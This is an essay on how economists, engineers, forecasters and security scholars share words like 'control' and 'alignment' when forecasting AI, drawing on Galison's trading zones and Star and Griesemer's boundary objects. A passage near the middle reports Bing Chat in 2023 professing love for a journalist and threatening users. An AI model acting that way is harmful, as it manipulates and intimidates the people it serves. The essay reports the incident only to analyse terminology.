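# Trading zones and boundary objects in forecasting the future of AI

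## How different disciplines forecast AI, and why their words differ

Several professions forecast artificial intelligence (AI) using much of the same vocabulary, but they mean different things by it. For example, an engineer, an economist and a security scholar might all agree that "AI capability will grow quickly over the next ten years". The engineer expects models to score higher on tests and finish harder tasks. The economist expects firms to produce more with the same workers and machines. The security scholar is thinking of a state or criminal group becoming able to do damage it cannot do now. One of them could be right and the other two wrong, since a model might pass every test without raising national output.

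Historians and sociologists of science have long studied how groups in this position work together. Their theories, along with some philosophy, offer a way to tell whether a shared word combines the fields' knowledge or hides a disagreement.

### Who forecasts, and what they produce

Machine learning evaluators test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme, and publish the scores. Forecasts in this tradition usually extend a line through past results. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) describe a successful example in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In the first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the curve, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997.

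Generalist forecasters estimate the probability of events in many fields and need not build or test AI themselves. Each probability is tied to a question with a date. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute put questions of this kind to a panel of AI experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Roughly half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. Some of that disagreement may come from experts reading the same question differently, and a median cannot show how much.

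Economists write growth models, equations that relate a country's output to its labour, capital and stock of ideas. *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, an account of a Stanford seminar in October 2025, describes a survey in which leading growth economists expected the world economy to grow by about 2% a year over the coming century. Some AI experts expect growth of 100% or more a year once AI can substitute for all kinds of human labour.

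In threat assessments, security scholars judge which actors could do which kind of harm, by what means, and how likely they are to try. Regulators set legal thresholds that determine when a duty applies. Nuclear power has a well-founded threshold. According to *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires designers of new reactors to show a theoretical frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. AI law has had more trouble setting thresholds. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given legal consequences to the engineer's word from the opening example by requiring developers to show that their models lacked "hazardous capabilities". The same essay finds little in the bill about what would count as one.

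Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that most other forecasts of AI did worse than the one about chess perhaps because chess had a rating that everybody accepted. Most forecasters had aimed at machine intelligence in general, which had no measure of progress in 2020. Newer terms have the same weakness. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that "control" can refer to the general problem of steering AI systems or to a specific set of safeguards for very advanced ones. Some people use "alignment" to mean alignment with one user's wishes, and others use it to mean alignment with the values of society. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the many senses of "alignment" allow disagreements about values to be mistaken for technical ones.

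### Kuhn's problem

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the classic account of why such differences might be fundamental. Before him, logical positivists such as Rudolf Carnap had hoped to base all of science on a language of plain observation reports. Such a language would let scientists compare two theories by translating the consequences of each into it and checking which set matched the facts.

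Kuhn denied that anyone could have a neutral language for comparing theories. In a passage that Peter Galison quotes in *Trading Zone*, Kuhn says that a point-by-point comparison of successive theories requires a vocabulary into which at least their empirical consequences can be translated "without loss or change", and that philosophers have given up hope of an ideal one. Observation reports already depend on theory. Kuhn called such theories incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure. His best-known example is mass. In Newton's theory a body's mass stays the same at any speed, while in Einstein's, as physicists then put it, mass rises with speed. Both camps can measure mass in the same way at low speeds, but Kuhn insisted that even then they mean different things by it. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend went further, concluding that what physicists take to be one experiment on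 mass is really two.

Kuhn's thesis rules out a complete and neutral translation, but people on the two sides can still compare results and cooperate, as Galison, a historian of physics, shows. Four theorists with rival ideas of the electron's mass, including Einstein, all accepted the same experiments as a test of their theories.

Kuhn's thesis may not carry over to AI, because he wrote about one theory replacing another within a single science, whereas economists and evaluators work side by side. Galison connects the two cases by pointing out that theorists and experimenters working in physics at the same time also have separate journals, conferences and circles for exchanging drafts, which are the signs Kuhn used to tell scientific communities apart. Theorists and experimenters often disagree about what exists and how to demonstrate it.

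The groups that forecast AI seem to fit the description. An evaluator trusts repeated test runs, a forecaster trusts a record of past predictions, and an economist trusts a model that fits decades of data. No one has a rule that converts a benchmark score into a growth rate without loss. Still, some of the misunderstandings are surely shallower than those Kuhn had in mind. Two people who mean different things by "control" may only need a second word for one of the meanings. Whether a dispute is shallow or deep has to be judged case by case.

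### What "integration" can mean

People often call for bringing these fields together but seldom specify what kind of union they mean. The account of the Stanford seminar ends by calling for a shared vocabulary across disciplines, and *AI Security Priorities* recommends a standard taxonomy. How much shared meaning people need depends on what they want to do together.

Often different disciplines only want to exchange results, so one group uses another's finding without being able to reproduce it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that writes scenarios about advanced AI, draws on the research group Epoch AI for expectations about how AI scales up, on Stanford's AI Index for effects on society, and on the analysts at SemiAnalysis for dependence on hardware. The groups then need to share only the terms that define the result, so that they agree on what the number measures.

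A joint model requires more, because it has to combine quantities from two fields in one equation. Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the company Mechanize, gave the Stanford audience an example. A data-centre chip that costs about $50,000 performs roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. If software used the chip as efficiently as the brain uses its own hardware, the chip could produce as much economic value in a year as a person does, and productive capacity could double annually. An engineer can check the chip's price and speed, and an economist can check the growth arithmetic, but neither field covers the assumption of brain-like efficiency on which the conclusion depends.

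The most demanding kind of integration is a merger, in which a new field forms with its own training and standards. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* gives string theory as an example. Physicists and mathematicians calculated the same number by different methods and got different answers, so they had to examine each other's methods, and the collaboration slowly became a field of its own. During the Second World War, physicists and radio engineers taught each other a great deal but remained separate professions. At present, the disciplines that forecast AI seem mostly to exchange results, with a few joint models.

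Two theories describe how groups with different concepts can work together. Galison uses the term "trading zone" for a setting in which groups with different concepts and standards of proof coordinate their work locally without sharing a worldview. He stresses the simplified languages that develop there, but *Trading zones revisited* (Collins, Evans and Gorman, 2017) treats these as only one of many ways such groups coordinate. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer, who studied a natural history museum, focused on what passes between groups. They describe a "boundary object" as a thing, document or concept loose enough for several groups to use in their own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same. Neither theory provides a way to tell whether two parties really disagree. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed the method of elimination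 for this, in which the parties stop using the suspect word and see whether they can still state a disagreement.

### Where researchers have applied the theories to AI

Most applications concern the tools and documents organisations use to build AI. *Data Cards* (2022) presents a standard description of a dataset that one reader can use for an audit and another for comparing datasets or repeating a study. People in the organisation that introduced the cards began writing them voluntarily. *AI LEGO* (2025) builds boundary objects into the early design of industrial AI systems, but warns that such objects solve little by themselves and that people must keep working to keep their meanings aligned. According to *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023), AI practitioners already use slide presentations as boundary objects but find them slow to make and poor as documentation.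 Van der Horst, Overdiek and Harbers (2023), in *Designing a Physical Boundary Object to Invite Dialogue about Power Relations*, made a physical object to start conversations about who holds power behind AI systems.

Two works from 2026 extend the approach to new settings. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. *Co-creation of AI technology, empowering curators of cultural heritage information* describes a trading zone in which scientists, engineers and heritage professionals developed repositories with a chatbot for searching them.

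These projects share an advantage that forecasters lack. When two readers disagree about what a Data Card says, they can open the dataset, whereas a forecast for 2040 describes something they can't yet examine.

Other writers apply the theories to words or to whole fields, and they differ over whether vagueness is good. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, treats "AI safety" as a boundary object. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used "safe" to cover harms such as discrimination in ordinary use, while SB 1047 concentrated on mass casualties and large financial damage, so a model could be safe under one document and unsafe under the other. Wang finds this looseness useful because it keeps the meaning open to political argument. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) attributes the lack of an agreed definition of "trustworthy AI" to four worldviews rather than to a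 technical gap. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* proposes the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use, as a boundary object between basic scientists, applied scientists and policymakers. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, portrays the field of AI safety as a trading zone between universities, firms, non-profits and governments, and holds that its ambiguities are productive. It draws on published experiments, collaboration networks and job advertisements.

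Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) take the opposite view in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*. They call psychological words such as "learning", "memory" and "trust" counterfeit boundary objects when used in the governance of AI agents. In their account, groups that share a genuine boundary object cooperate knowing that they interpret it differently, while groups that share a counterfeit one each believe that the others interpret it as they do.

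Their example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in February 2023 professed love for a journalist and threatened users. Microsoft's blog described the model as "confused" by long conversations, and the company limited the number of turns and ended sessions in which users mentioned feelings. Lasser-Chere and colleagues think that a plainer description, of statistical outputs that drift as a conversation grows, would have made other remedies easier to see, such as automatic drift detection. They concede that they cannot show that Microsoft's engineers would then have decided differently, and that turn limits make sense under either description. The concept is still useful, but it depends on what each group believes about the others. Establishing those beliefs would require asking the groups, which a conceptual paper does not do.

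None of these eleven applications of the two theories to AI concerns forecasting, and searches aimed specifically at AI forecasting found no others. The closest study is *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise*, which examines how much optimistic visions of AI in humanitarian work differ even when they seem to agree. It relies on a different body of theory, the sociology of expectations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did bring several professions together on forecasting, but their aim was to rank research questions and methods. They invited 32 experts, with backgrounds mainly in economics, technological forecasting and AI forecasting, and 15 took part.

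### Four questions for a shared word

No published study does this for forecasting, so the questions below and their answers in the AI cases that follow are new analysis based on the two theories and Chalmers's test.

1. What does each group take the word to mean?
2. What do the groups exchange by means of it?
3. What disagreement survives when nobody may use the word?
4. Who fixed the meaning?

One of the words that Lasser-Chere and colleagues discuss is "learning". To an engineer, it means that training on data has changed a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A manager may instead picture an employee who improves on the job. When they decide whether to use the system, the two make a trade in which the engineer describes the system and the manager approves its use under some level of supervision.

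Part of the disagreement over whether an agent is "learning" is verbal. In the systems Lasser-Chere and colleagues have in mind, the weights do not change while the agent talks to customers, and a manager who hears this has no reason to dispute it. But many agents keep stored notes from earlier sessions, and the manager may hold that an agent with a long, clean record has earned more freedom. Lasser-Chere and colleagues accept past performance as evidence of reliability under familiar conditions, but deny that it reveals a character people could rely on in new ones. The two sides can state this difference without the word "learning", and it affects how closely people should watch the agent.

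The manager's sense of the word came from psychology and everyday speech, as did its assumption of a continuous person who carries experience forward. That sense shaped the decision without any regulator or engineer having to choose it.

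## How trading zones work among physicists and engineers

In *Trading Plans*, Galison (2013) traces the idea of a trading zone to a difficulty in his own research. In the 1980s he argued that physics contains three groups, theorists, experimenters and instrument makers, each with its own standards for deciding what is real. This made Kuhn's problem worse, because people working on the same physics in the same year now seemed as unable to understand each other as the followers of successive theories. In autumn 1989 Galison learned from linguists at Stanford about the simplified languages that develop in ports and other places where strangers have to deal with each other. Those languages suggested how groups could cooperate on one task while disagreeing about most other things.

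### The mass of a fast electron

In the early twentieth century, Max Abraham, H. A. Lorentz, Henri Poincaré and Albert Einstein disagreed about what an electron's mass is. Abraham and Lorentz believed that it came entirely from the electron's interaction with its own electromagnetic field. Because they also thought matter was made of electrons, they regarded electricity as basic and mechanical mass as a consequence of it. Abraham pictured the electron as a rigid sphere with charge spread evenly over its surface. Lorentz thought that it flattened as it moved through the ether, the medium then thought to fill space. Poincaré kept the flattened electron and added a non-electromagnetic force to stop it from blowing apart. Einstein gave up the attempt to explain mass by electricity and started from how people measure space and time with rulers and clocks.

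Kaufmann and Bucherer used electric and magnetic fields to deflect fast electrons. An electron with more mass swerves less, so the amount of deflection gave a value for the electron's mass at right angles to its direction of travel. Physicists could calculate this quantity from any of the four theories.

One set of Kaufmann's results contradicted Lorentz's theory, and Lorentz wrote that he would have to abandon the flattened electron and was "at the end of my Latin". Poincaré admitted that the whole theory might be in danger. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment properly, but he never claimed the experiment was irrelevant. He calculated what his own theory predicted for the same quantity, analysed Kaufmann's data in detail, and designed a variation on the experiment that he hoped someone would run.

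Feyerabend held that such a measurement was really several experiments, and he offered three explanations for why physicists saw only one. They might care about formulas but not about what the formulas mean, switch between theories too fast to notice, or simply be mistaken. Galison rejects all three. He argues that Einstein cared a great deal about what his theory meant, and that no published or unpublished paper shows Einstein calculating how charge is distributed on an electron, or Lorentz starting from Einstein's premises. Both men also knew that they differed, since Lorentz remarked that Einstein "simply postulates what we have deduced". The argument from the papers is the weakest, because a person can follow a rival's reasoning without writing it down. But Lorentz's remark makes it hard to believe that he had failed to notice the difference.

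Galison concludes that the physicists were traders. They agreed on what happened to the plates, tubes and fields in the laboratory, and on which results would count against which theory, but outside the laboratory their ideas of mass differed.

### Money that comes back

Galison took the comparison with trade from anthropology, and his main example comes from Michael Taussig's work in southern Colombia. Landowners there treat money as neutral and able to accumulate into capital. Some peasants who work for and buy from them believe that a banknote can be baptised. A godparent-to-be hides a peso note in one hand while the priest baptises a child, and the note receives the blessing and the child's name instead of the child. The owner later spends the note while quietly calling it by name three times. It is then supposed to return with other notes, usually from the pocket of whoever accepted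 it.

When a peasant buys eggs in a landowner's shop, the two understand the money in incompatible ways, but the sale works because they only have to agree on how much money buys how many eggs. In physics, theorists offer predictions and experimenters offer results. A theorist may be deeply convinced that a particle exists because the central principles of the theory require it, while the experimenter sees the particle as one more curious hypothesis to test in the next run of the data analysis.

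Some critics think the word "trade" implies free-market economics. Galison replies in *Trading with the Enemy* that people also exchange gifts and barter goods, and that a peasant community in Panama found the idea of profit almost incomprehensible. His theory requires only that two parties accept an exchange.

### Room 4-133

Theorists and experimenters had traded over the electron by post, but during the Second World War the US government's radar project put several professions in the same building. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began in late 1940 with a British device that produced microwaves suitable for radar. Its first members moved into room 4-133 and sat according to which part of the radar set they worked on, whatever their training. An electrical engineer had a desk beside a physicist who had studied cosmic rays. In the corner for the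 indicator, which displays the image, a former sound engineer from the film studio Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer worked with a physicist from Yale. Theoretical physicists had no desks at first and visited as consultants.

One experimental physicist explained at the time that the seating mattered because seminars seldom went into enough detail to be useful and nobody read the written reports. The quickest way to spread a new circuit was to have people work in the same group.

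Julian Schwinger, a theoretical physicist, had to find a usable way to calculate with microwaves. Engineers normally work out a circuit from its resistors, capacitors and wires. That method fails for microwaves because their wavelength is about the size of the components, and an ordinary wire would radiate the energy away. Engineers had to send the waves through hollow metal pipes and cavities. Schwinger's group derived rules for these pipes from Maxwell's equations, the general laws of electricity and magnetism. But solving the equations again for every new shape was slow, and engineers did not work that way.

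Engineers already analyzed complicated devices, such as loudspeakers, by calculating with an imaginary circuit of purely electrical parts that would give the same output for the same input. Schwinger adopted this method. He solved the field equations for a piece of pipe and expressed the answer as an "equivalent circuit", so that engineers could do the rest with ordinary algebra. Galison denies that this was translation, because neither side had the finished vocabulary beforehand. Voltage and current have no simple meaning inside a hollow pipe, so the engineers had to change how they used those words, and the physicists dropped most of their theory.

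The exchange also changed physics. After the war Schwinger returned to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact. Physicists had managed little beyond first approximations, and nobody could calculate what happened at arbitrarily high energies. In 1947 he treated that region as he had treated the awkward parts of a pipe. He summarized the details that no experiment could reach in a few parameters and calculated only what experimenters could measure. Physicists call this method renormalization, and Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum theory, never accepted it.

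The origin of an idea is hard to prove, but Schwinger connected his work on radar to his work in quantum electrodynamics. So did Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who worked on radar for Japan and reached similar results in quantum electrodynamics. Galison's account is more convincing because two theorists on opposite sides of the war recalled the same influence.

Lenfle and Söderlund (2019), in *Large-Scale Innovative Projects as Temporary Trading Zones*, use the Radiation Laboratory to explain how large projects coordinate people who are new to one another and whose task has never been done before. They find that a common language came from the interaction of words, physical objects and project management tools, such as schedules.

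### From jargon to creole

Linguists distinguish stages in the growth of a contact language, and Galison applies them to science. A jargon is a handful of terms that two groups share. A pidgin is a reduced language, built from at least two others, with enough grammar for a limited purpose such as trade. Nobody speaks it as a first language. It becomes a creole if children grow up speaking it and extend it to everything people need to say.

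Police Motu, in what is now Papua New Guinea, is a partial example of this growth. The Motu people simplified their own language to trade pots and sea products for game. Under British rule the colonial police, many of whom did not speak Motu, adopted the simplified version and expanded it for their work. They often arrested men of high standing, who brought the language home from prison and gave it prestige. Eventually people used it on the radio and in everyday life.

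Galison finds a scientific pidgin in two particle physics textbooks that James Bjorken and Sidney Drell published in 1964 and 1965, one written with experimenters in mind and the other for theorists. The experimenters' volume teaches Feynman diagrams, drawings that stand for parts of a calculation. The reader draws the diagrams for a collision, converts them into formulas by fixed rules, and works out how likely the collision is. Most of the proofs are in the theorists' volume. Even the central symbol means different things, describing a single particle in one book and creating and destroying particles at every point of space and time in the other. Readers of either book can still agree with readers of the other on how light scatters from an electron. Some of the experimenters' calculations are longer than the theorists' proofs, so the pidgin is not easier.

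After the war, the radar techniques developed into what Galison calls a creole. Universities taught them as a body of practice, and students could train in microwave electronics without becoming field theorists or traditional radio engineers. Biochemistry is another, larger example.

Most contact languages do not get that far. *Complex Systems Science* (2012), a study of links between scientific disciplines, notes that trading zones only rarely settle into an independent culture. Pidgins of Korean and English disappeared when the Korean War ended. "Neutronics", a field that nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to found after 1945, came to almost nothing. Galison suggests that a pidgin lasts longer when it draws on three or more languages, because no single group can then absorb it back into its own language, but he admits that this is speculation.

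Galison defends calling all this "language" against the objection that the word is only a metaphor. He points out that people already speak of programming languages and the language of algebra, and that diagrams and circuits also have rules for combining their parts. This is a fair reply, but it makes the term so broad that we learn little from the mere presence of a language. Details such as what Bjorken and Drell left out for experimenters are more useful evidence.

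### Why disunity might be a strength

Galison argues that science is stable because it is not unified. The logical positivists thought common observations made it stable, while their critics, who also saw science as disunified, concluded that a change of theory disrupted everything at once. Theory, experiment and instruments seldom change together. Their breaks are staggered like the joints in a brick wall, so continuity in one helps the others through a break. When quantum mechanics overturned physical theory in 1926 and 1927, for example, experimenters went on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before.

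The history supports the claim that the breaks often fall at different times. It is harder to show that disunity causes the stability, because that would take a comparison with an equally successful science whose practitioners all worked in the same way. Galison instead offers analogies, such as laminated materials and cables made of many strands, and concedes that the analogies eventually fail. He also says that local coordination does not guarantee that science moves closer to the truth. Still, if he is right, a vocabulary that made every AI forecaster think alike could remove a useful check, since an economist who shared an engineer's assumptions would also share any mistakes in them.

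### Cooperation without a new language

Collins and colleagues treat pidgins and creoles as only one way for groups to coordinate. They classify trading zones by whether one group coerces the other and by whether the groups merge into one culture.

| | The groups merge | The groups stay distinct |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Inter-language zone: chemists and biologists form biochemistry | Fractionated zone: astronomers and gravitational-wave physicists share only an object or a way of talking |
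| **Coerced** | Subversive zone: a conquering power replaces local ways with its own | Enforced zone: galley slaves row for a master |

One side may need to know very little. The galley slaves pull on a pole to avoid punishment and may not know that they are moving a ship. Coercion combined with merging is harder to find in a pure form. Historians once wrote as if London had remade Delhi without being changed in return, but Galison points out that they had abandoned this approach by the end of the 1960s. Even slaveholding societies adopted a great deal from the people they enslaved.

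The Radiation Laboratory is hard to place on the scale of coercion, because its members had volunteered for a common cause but the war left them little choice about working together. Physicists ran the programme and had more prestige than the radio engineers. Linguists have found that when a pidgin forms between unequal groups, the weaker group often supplies the grammar and the stronger group most of the words. Galison suspects the same happened here, with engineers contributing the methods of calculation and physicists the terms. If so, counting whose words survive would be a poor way to judge who influenced whom.

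In a fractionated zone, people can cooperate through a boundary object or through interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work. Contributory expertise, as a review in American Scientist (2008) defines it, is enough skill and unspoken know-how to take full part in an activity, such as running experiments. Collins studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from violent events among the stars. His test is whether an outsider could pass for one of them in a conversation that avoided mathematics and equipment.

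Galison finds the test persuasive but treats such conversation as another pidgin, the simplified language physicists already use over lunch. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, object that Collins defines the category so broadly that activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators all count as equals in knowledge. They add that he misunderstands the role of the body in expertise. Collins and Evans (2016), in *Expertise Revisited I*, concede that the relation between interactional and contributory expertise has been "ambivalent and unsatisfactory". The objection matters for AI, where many fluent commentators have never trained a model. They can ask an engineer good questions but may not be able to judge the answers.

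In 2017 Collins and colleagues added four further arrangements to their grid:

- **Ambassadors.** A group sends a few members to live among another group and learn how it thinks. The gravitational-wave physicists needed astronomers to point telescopes at the source of a possible signal, so they sent people to spend time with them. An email from December 2016 shows the result, with one physicist advising colleagues that the astronomers would prefer more alerts to fewer.
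- **Referred expertise.** Someone trained in one field joins another and brings the old knowledge along, as some astrophysicists did when they joined the gravitational-wave project.
- **Deliverables.** One group orders a specified product from another. The person who installs a seismometer near a detector need not know that the detector exists.
- **Multidisciplinary projects.** Many specialists each deliver a piece, and none of them has to understand the whole.

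Collins and Evans learned the limits of deliverables when their group in Cardiff hired a software firm to write a program for its experiments. They expected the programmers to adjust the work as they came to understand it. The firm did only what the contract specified and charged extra for changes, so the group hired its own programmer, who became part of the research team. Collins and colleagues are even more pessimistic about multidisciplinary projects. Funders assume that the pieces will fit together, but the manager would need interactional expertise in every discipline involved. They give examples of the other three arrangements but none of a multidisciplinary project that worked.

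A think tank that takes a projection of computing power from a research group is in effect ordering a finished product. This works as long as the question doesn't change. If the think tank wants to know whether the trend would continue through a war or a shortage of electricity, it needs someone who understands both the model and the reason for asking.

### Coordination or understanding

Galison's slogan is that laboratories are about "the coordination between action and belief, not about translation". His cases differ, though, in how much the traders understood. In the Colombian shop, understanding might have stopped the trade, since a landowner who came to believe in baptised notes would have good reason to refuse them. Lorentz and Einstein knew exactly where they disagreed. Schwinger understood the engineers' way of thinking well enough to use it on a problem no engineer had posed.

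The anthropologist Zeitlyn (2026), in *Trading Zones Between Thick and Thin*, asks how little understanding trade requires. In silent trade, the parties never meet. Each leaves goods in a neutral place beside the other's, and they adjust the piles until both are satisfied. Zeitlyn accepts that even this requires a shared idea of exchange. A more troubling case comes from Macao, where Portuguese and Chinese residents dealt with each other for centuries. Both sides thought they knew what was going on, but they disagreed about whether a payment made for a child was a form of slavery, and neither changed its mind.

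An exchange can last for generations without improving anyone's understanding. Neither Galison nor Zeitlyn proposes a test for identifying the exchanges that do improve it, but one sign would be whether the exchange changes how a group works among its own members. Radar changed how Schwinger did theoretical physics, whereas in Macao each side kept its old view. Similarly, when an economist cites an AI benchmark, the two fields have combined some knowledge if the score alters a term in the growth model, but probably not if it appears only in the paper's introduction.

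Another problem with the comparison to foreign trade is that physicists and engineers have so much in common. Those at MIT had studied much of the same mathematics, spoke English and wanted the same radar sets. Peoples who share that much hardly need a pidgin, so those who do need one may have little in common with physicists. Galison answers that historians have to research whether two groups form separate subcultures, by looking for practices, values and meanings that go together and stay fairly stable. He does not expect to find separate subcultures everywhere. Physics in Galileo's time was not divided between theorists and experimenters, and the nineteenth-century physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was both.

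This shows that the groups can differ, but not how much of their cooperation came from the new language and how much from shared schooling. The people in the physics cases had both, so those cases cannot separate the two. AI forecasters vary in how much of each they have. Economists and machine learning evaluators usually know the same statistics, while a security scholar who works from case histories may have less training in common with them.

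### Something both sides can check

In Galison's best cases, the traders could find out when one of them was wrong. Radar engineers could see whether a set worked. Kaufmann's electrons left marks on photographic plates, and every theorist accepted those marks as evidence.

The clearest example is what Galison calls the smallest trading zone imaginable, the disputed number that first brought string theorists and mathematicians together. Mathematicians had spent decades counting the curves of various kinds that fit on a certain surface, and had found 2,875 of the simplest kind and 609,250 of the next. For the third kind, two Norwegian mathematicians used a computer and got 2,682,549,425, while physicists using string theory got 317,206,375. The Norwegians then found an error in their program, and the corrected program gave the physicists' number.

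People can also work together without a measurement if they have a common object in front of them. In *Trading Plans*, Galison describes duck hunters and conservationists who joined forces to save a wetland near New York from developers. They dealt with the rules and finances of that one piece of land, where anyone could see whether the ducks were still there, without reaching a consensus about hunting or nature. Galison does not regard the result as a compromise either.

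A forecast for 2040 doesn't yet give both sides something to examine together, such as a plate, a number or a wetland. By the time anyone can check it, the decisions it was meant to guide will have been made. Forecasters can instead ask questions that will be settled sooner, as they did with chess ratings, but this only works under two conditions. Each side has to accept that the answer bears on its own view, as Einstein did when he worked out a prediction for Kaufmann's experiment. The rival views also have to predict different results for a measurement that people can make. A rigid electron and a flattened one behave almost identically at low speeds, so the experimenters needed fast ones. Similarly, if two people expect the same benchmark scores until 2028 but very different economies after 2035, benchmark scores before 2028 can't show which of them is right.

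In psychology, Daniel Kahneman promoted "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents design an experiment together, and Zeitlyn counts this as a trading zone. Forecasters who disagree about AI could similarly look for the earliest observation on which their predictions differ, though it may come too late to be useful.

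## How boundary objects worked in a natural history museum

The Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, depended on people with far less in common than the physicists and radio engineers at MIT. Its animals came from professional zoologists, a wealthy heiress, amateur naturalists and backwoods trappers, some of whom had no interest in science. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) studied the museum's work from 1907 to 1939 to find out how these people produced usable scientific data together. They credit both boundary objects and standard methods, but people who borrow the theory often leave out the methods.

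### What each group wanted

Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, wanted to extend Darwin's theory. Darwin had said little about the environmental forces that drive natural selection, and Grinnell thought the environment itself evolved and pushed species to change. To show this, he needed to know which animals lived together in a given place, at what hour and season, and how that changed over decades. Occasional purchased specimens were of little use to him, so he preferred salaried collectors who handed in everything they found. He also wanted a centre of scientific authority on the west coast, where biologists were still struggling for recognition from colleagues in the east.

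Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for it. She saw California's wildlife disappearing and wanted a careful record of it, but cared little about the content of Grinnell's theories. She camped, hunted and trapped, and gave the museum more than 20,000 specimens. She also hired and fired the staff and approved each expedition.

Amateur collectors, many of them members of bird-watching and conservation clubs, hoped to contribute to scholarship and to win respect for their conservation work. They also enjoyed camping and trying to outwit the animals, though they often failed. One morning in March 1911 Louise Kellogg, Alexander's companion on many expeditions, found two voles in 21 traps, and other animals had stolen the bait from several more.

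Trappers mostly wanted money, though some accepted hunting tips or an edible animal in exchange for a rare one. Alexander complained that she could hardly get a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull. University administrators judged the museum by the funds and prestige it brought in. The university's president upset Alexander by praising her work in terms of its cost, and Grinnell reassured her that such men "don't know any better".

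Star and Griesemer admit that their account favours the managers' view, because the university kept Grinnell's and Alexander's papers in a central archive. They describe the trappers' outlook mainly through Alexander's complaints, and a trapper might have described the arrangement differently.

### The same specimen in different hands

Star and Griesemer define boundary objects as objects "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" of the people who use them but "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". They can be physical things or ideas. A boundary object is loosely structured when several groups use it together, and each group gives it a tighter structure for its own work.

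A trapper could sell a labeled gopher specimen, and an amateur could be proud of contributing it. For Alexander it preserved a piece of California, and for Grinnell it was evidence. He combined it with other specimens to list the species found in one place. Where the ranges of several species overlapped, he marked an ecological unit on a map. He and his colleagues also mapped conditions such as temperature and rainfall and laid these maps over the first. The closest matches suggested which conditions limited where the animals could live. The trapper and Grinnell could cooperate without the trapper knowing what a life zone was or Grinnell caring what the skin would sell for.

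Star and Griesemer found four types of boundary object at the museum:

| Type | What it is | Example at the museum | Difference it helps people manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repository** | An indexed collection from which each group takes what it needs | The museum's collection of specimens | Groups study things of different sizes, from one animal to a whole region |
| **Ideal type** | A simplified description that fits no single case exactly | The species | Some groups work with concrete things and others with abstractions |
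| **Coincident boundaries** | One outline that groups fill with different contents | The map of California | Groups have different goals and gather data separately |
| **Standardised form** | A fixed layout for recording the same facts everywhere | The form that collectors filled in for each animal | Workers are far apart and local conditions vary |

The map shows how little the groups had to agree on. Amateurs and conservationists drew roads, trails and campsites inside the outline of the state, while biologists filled the same outline with shaded life zones. Limiting the collection to California suited the university, which had a duty to serve the state, and the conservationists, who wanted to protect its wildlife. It also gave Grinnell a bounded area to study.

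People could agree on where to collect specimens without accepting a theory of evolution, and Grinnell could build riskier claims on that limited agreement. Star and Griesemer add that no one person designed the boundary objects, which developed as the groups worked together. This suggests that writing a good definition may not be enough to bring AI forecasters together.

### The rules for collecting

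Grinnell designed the museum's methods. One of his handouts told collectors to number everything from an expedition in a single series, whether it was a skin, a nest or an animal killed on the road. They had to record the altitude and county, make their entries in a set order, and attend "minutely to proper punctuation". The contents of an animal's cheek pouches went into a small envelope or box with its own label. A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without a label is "just dead meat". Collectors were to write full notes even when the details seemed unimportant, because nobody could predict what later scientists would need.

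These rules covered how to collect but not why. An amateur could follow them without knowing any ecology, and two people who disagreed about evolution could fill in the same kind of notebook. Grinnell also had to keep the rules simple enough for someone camping in the wilderness and bargaining with farmers. Collectors who followed them received money or scientific recognition and could still enjoy the trip.

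Without these strict rules, the groups would still have valued the animals for different reasons, but Grinnell could not have used what the others brought in. People who leave the rules out of the explanation attribute their effects to vagueness. Forecasting tournaments do something similar when organisers fix in advance the date and evidence that will settle a question. People with opposite views of AI can then answer the same question, provided they read the rules in the same way.

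Star and Griesemer say that shared rules are "sure to fail" if they simply impose one group's vision on the rest. One successful museum is not enough to establish that, and enforced trading zones have sometimes lasted a long time. But the claim fits the museum, where the collectors were volunteers and could have declined to take part.

### What Star thought readers had missed

Star (2010), in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !*, the French version of a paper titled *This Is Not a Boundary Object*, objected to how other scholars used the idea. Many had reduced it to interpretive flexibility, the property of meaning different things to different groups. Star says that the original theory had three components:

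- **Interpretive flexibility.** Groups understand the object differently.
- **Working needs.** The information that the groups need, and the way they organise their work, shape the object.
- **Movement between loose and precise use.** People go back and forth between the vague version they share and the detailed version that each group uses for itself.

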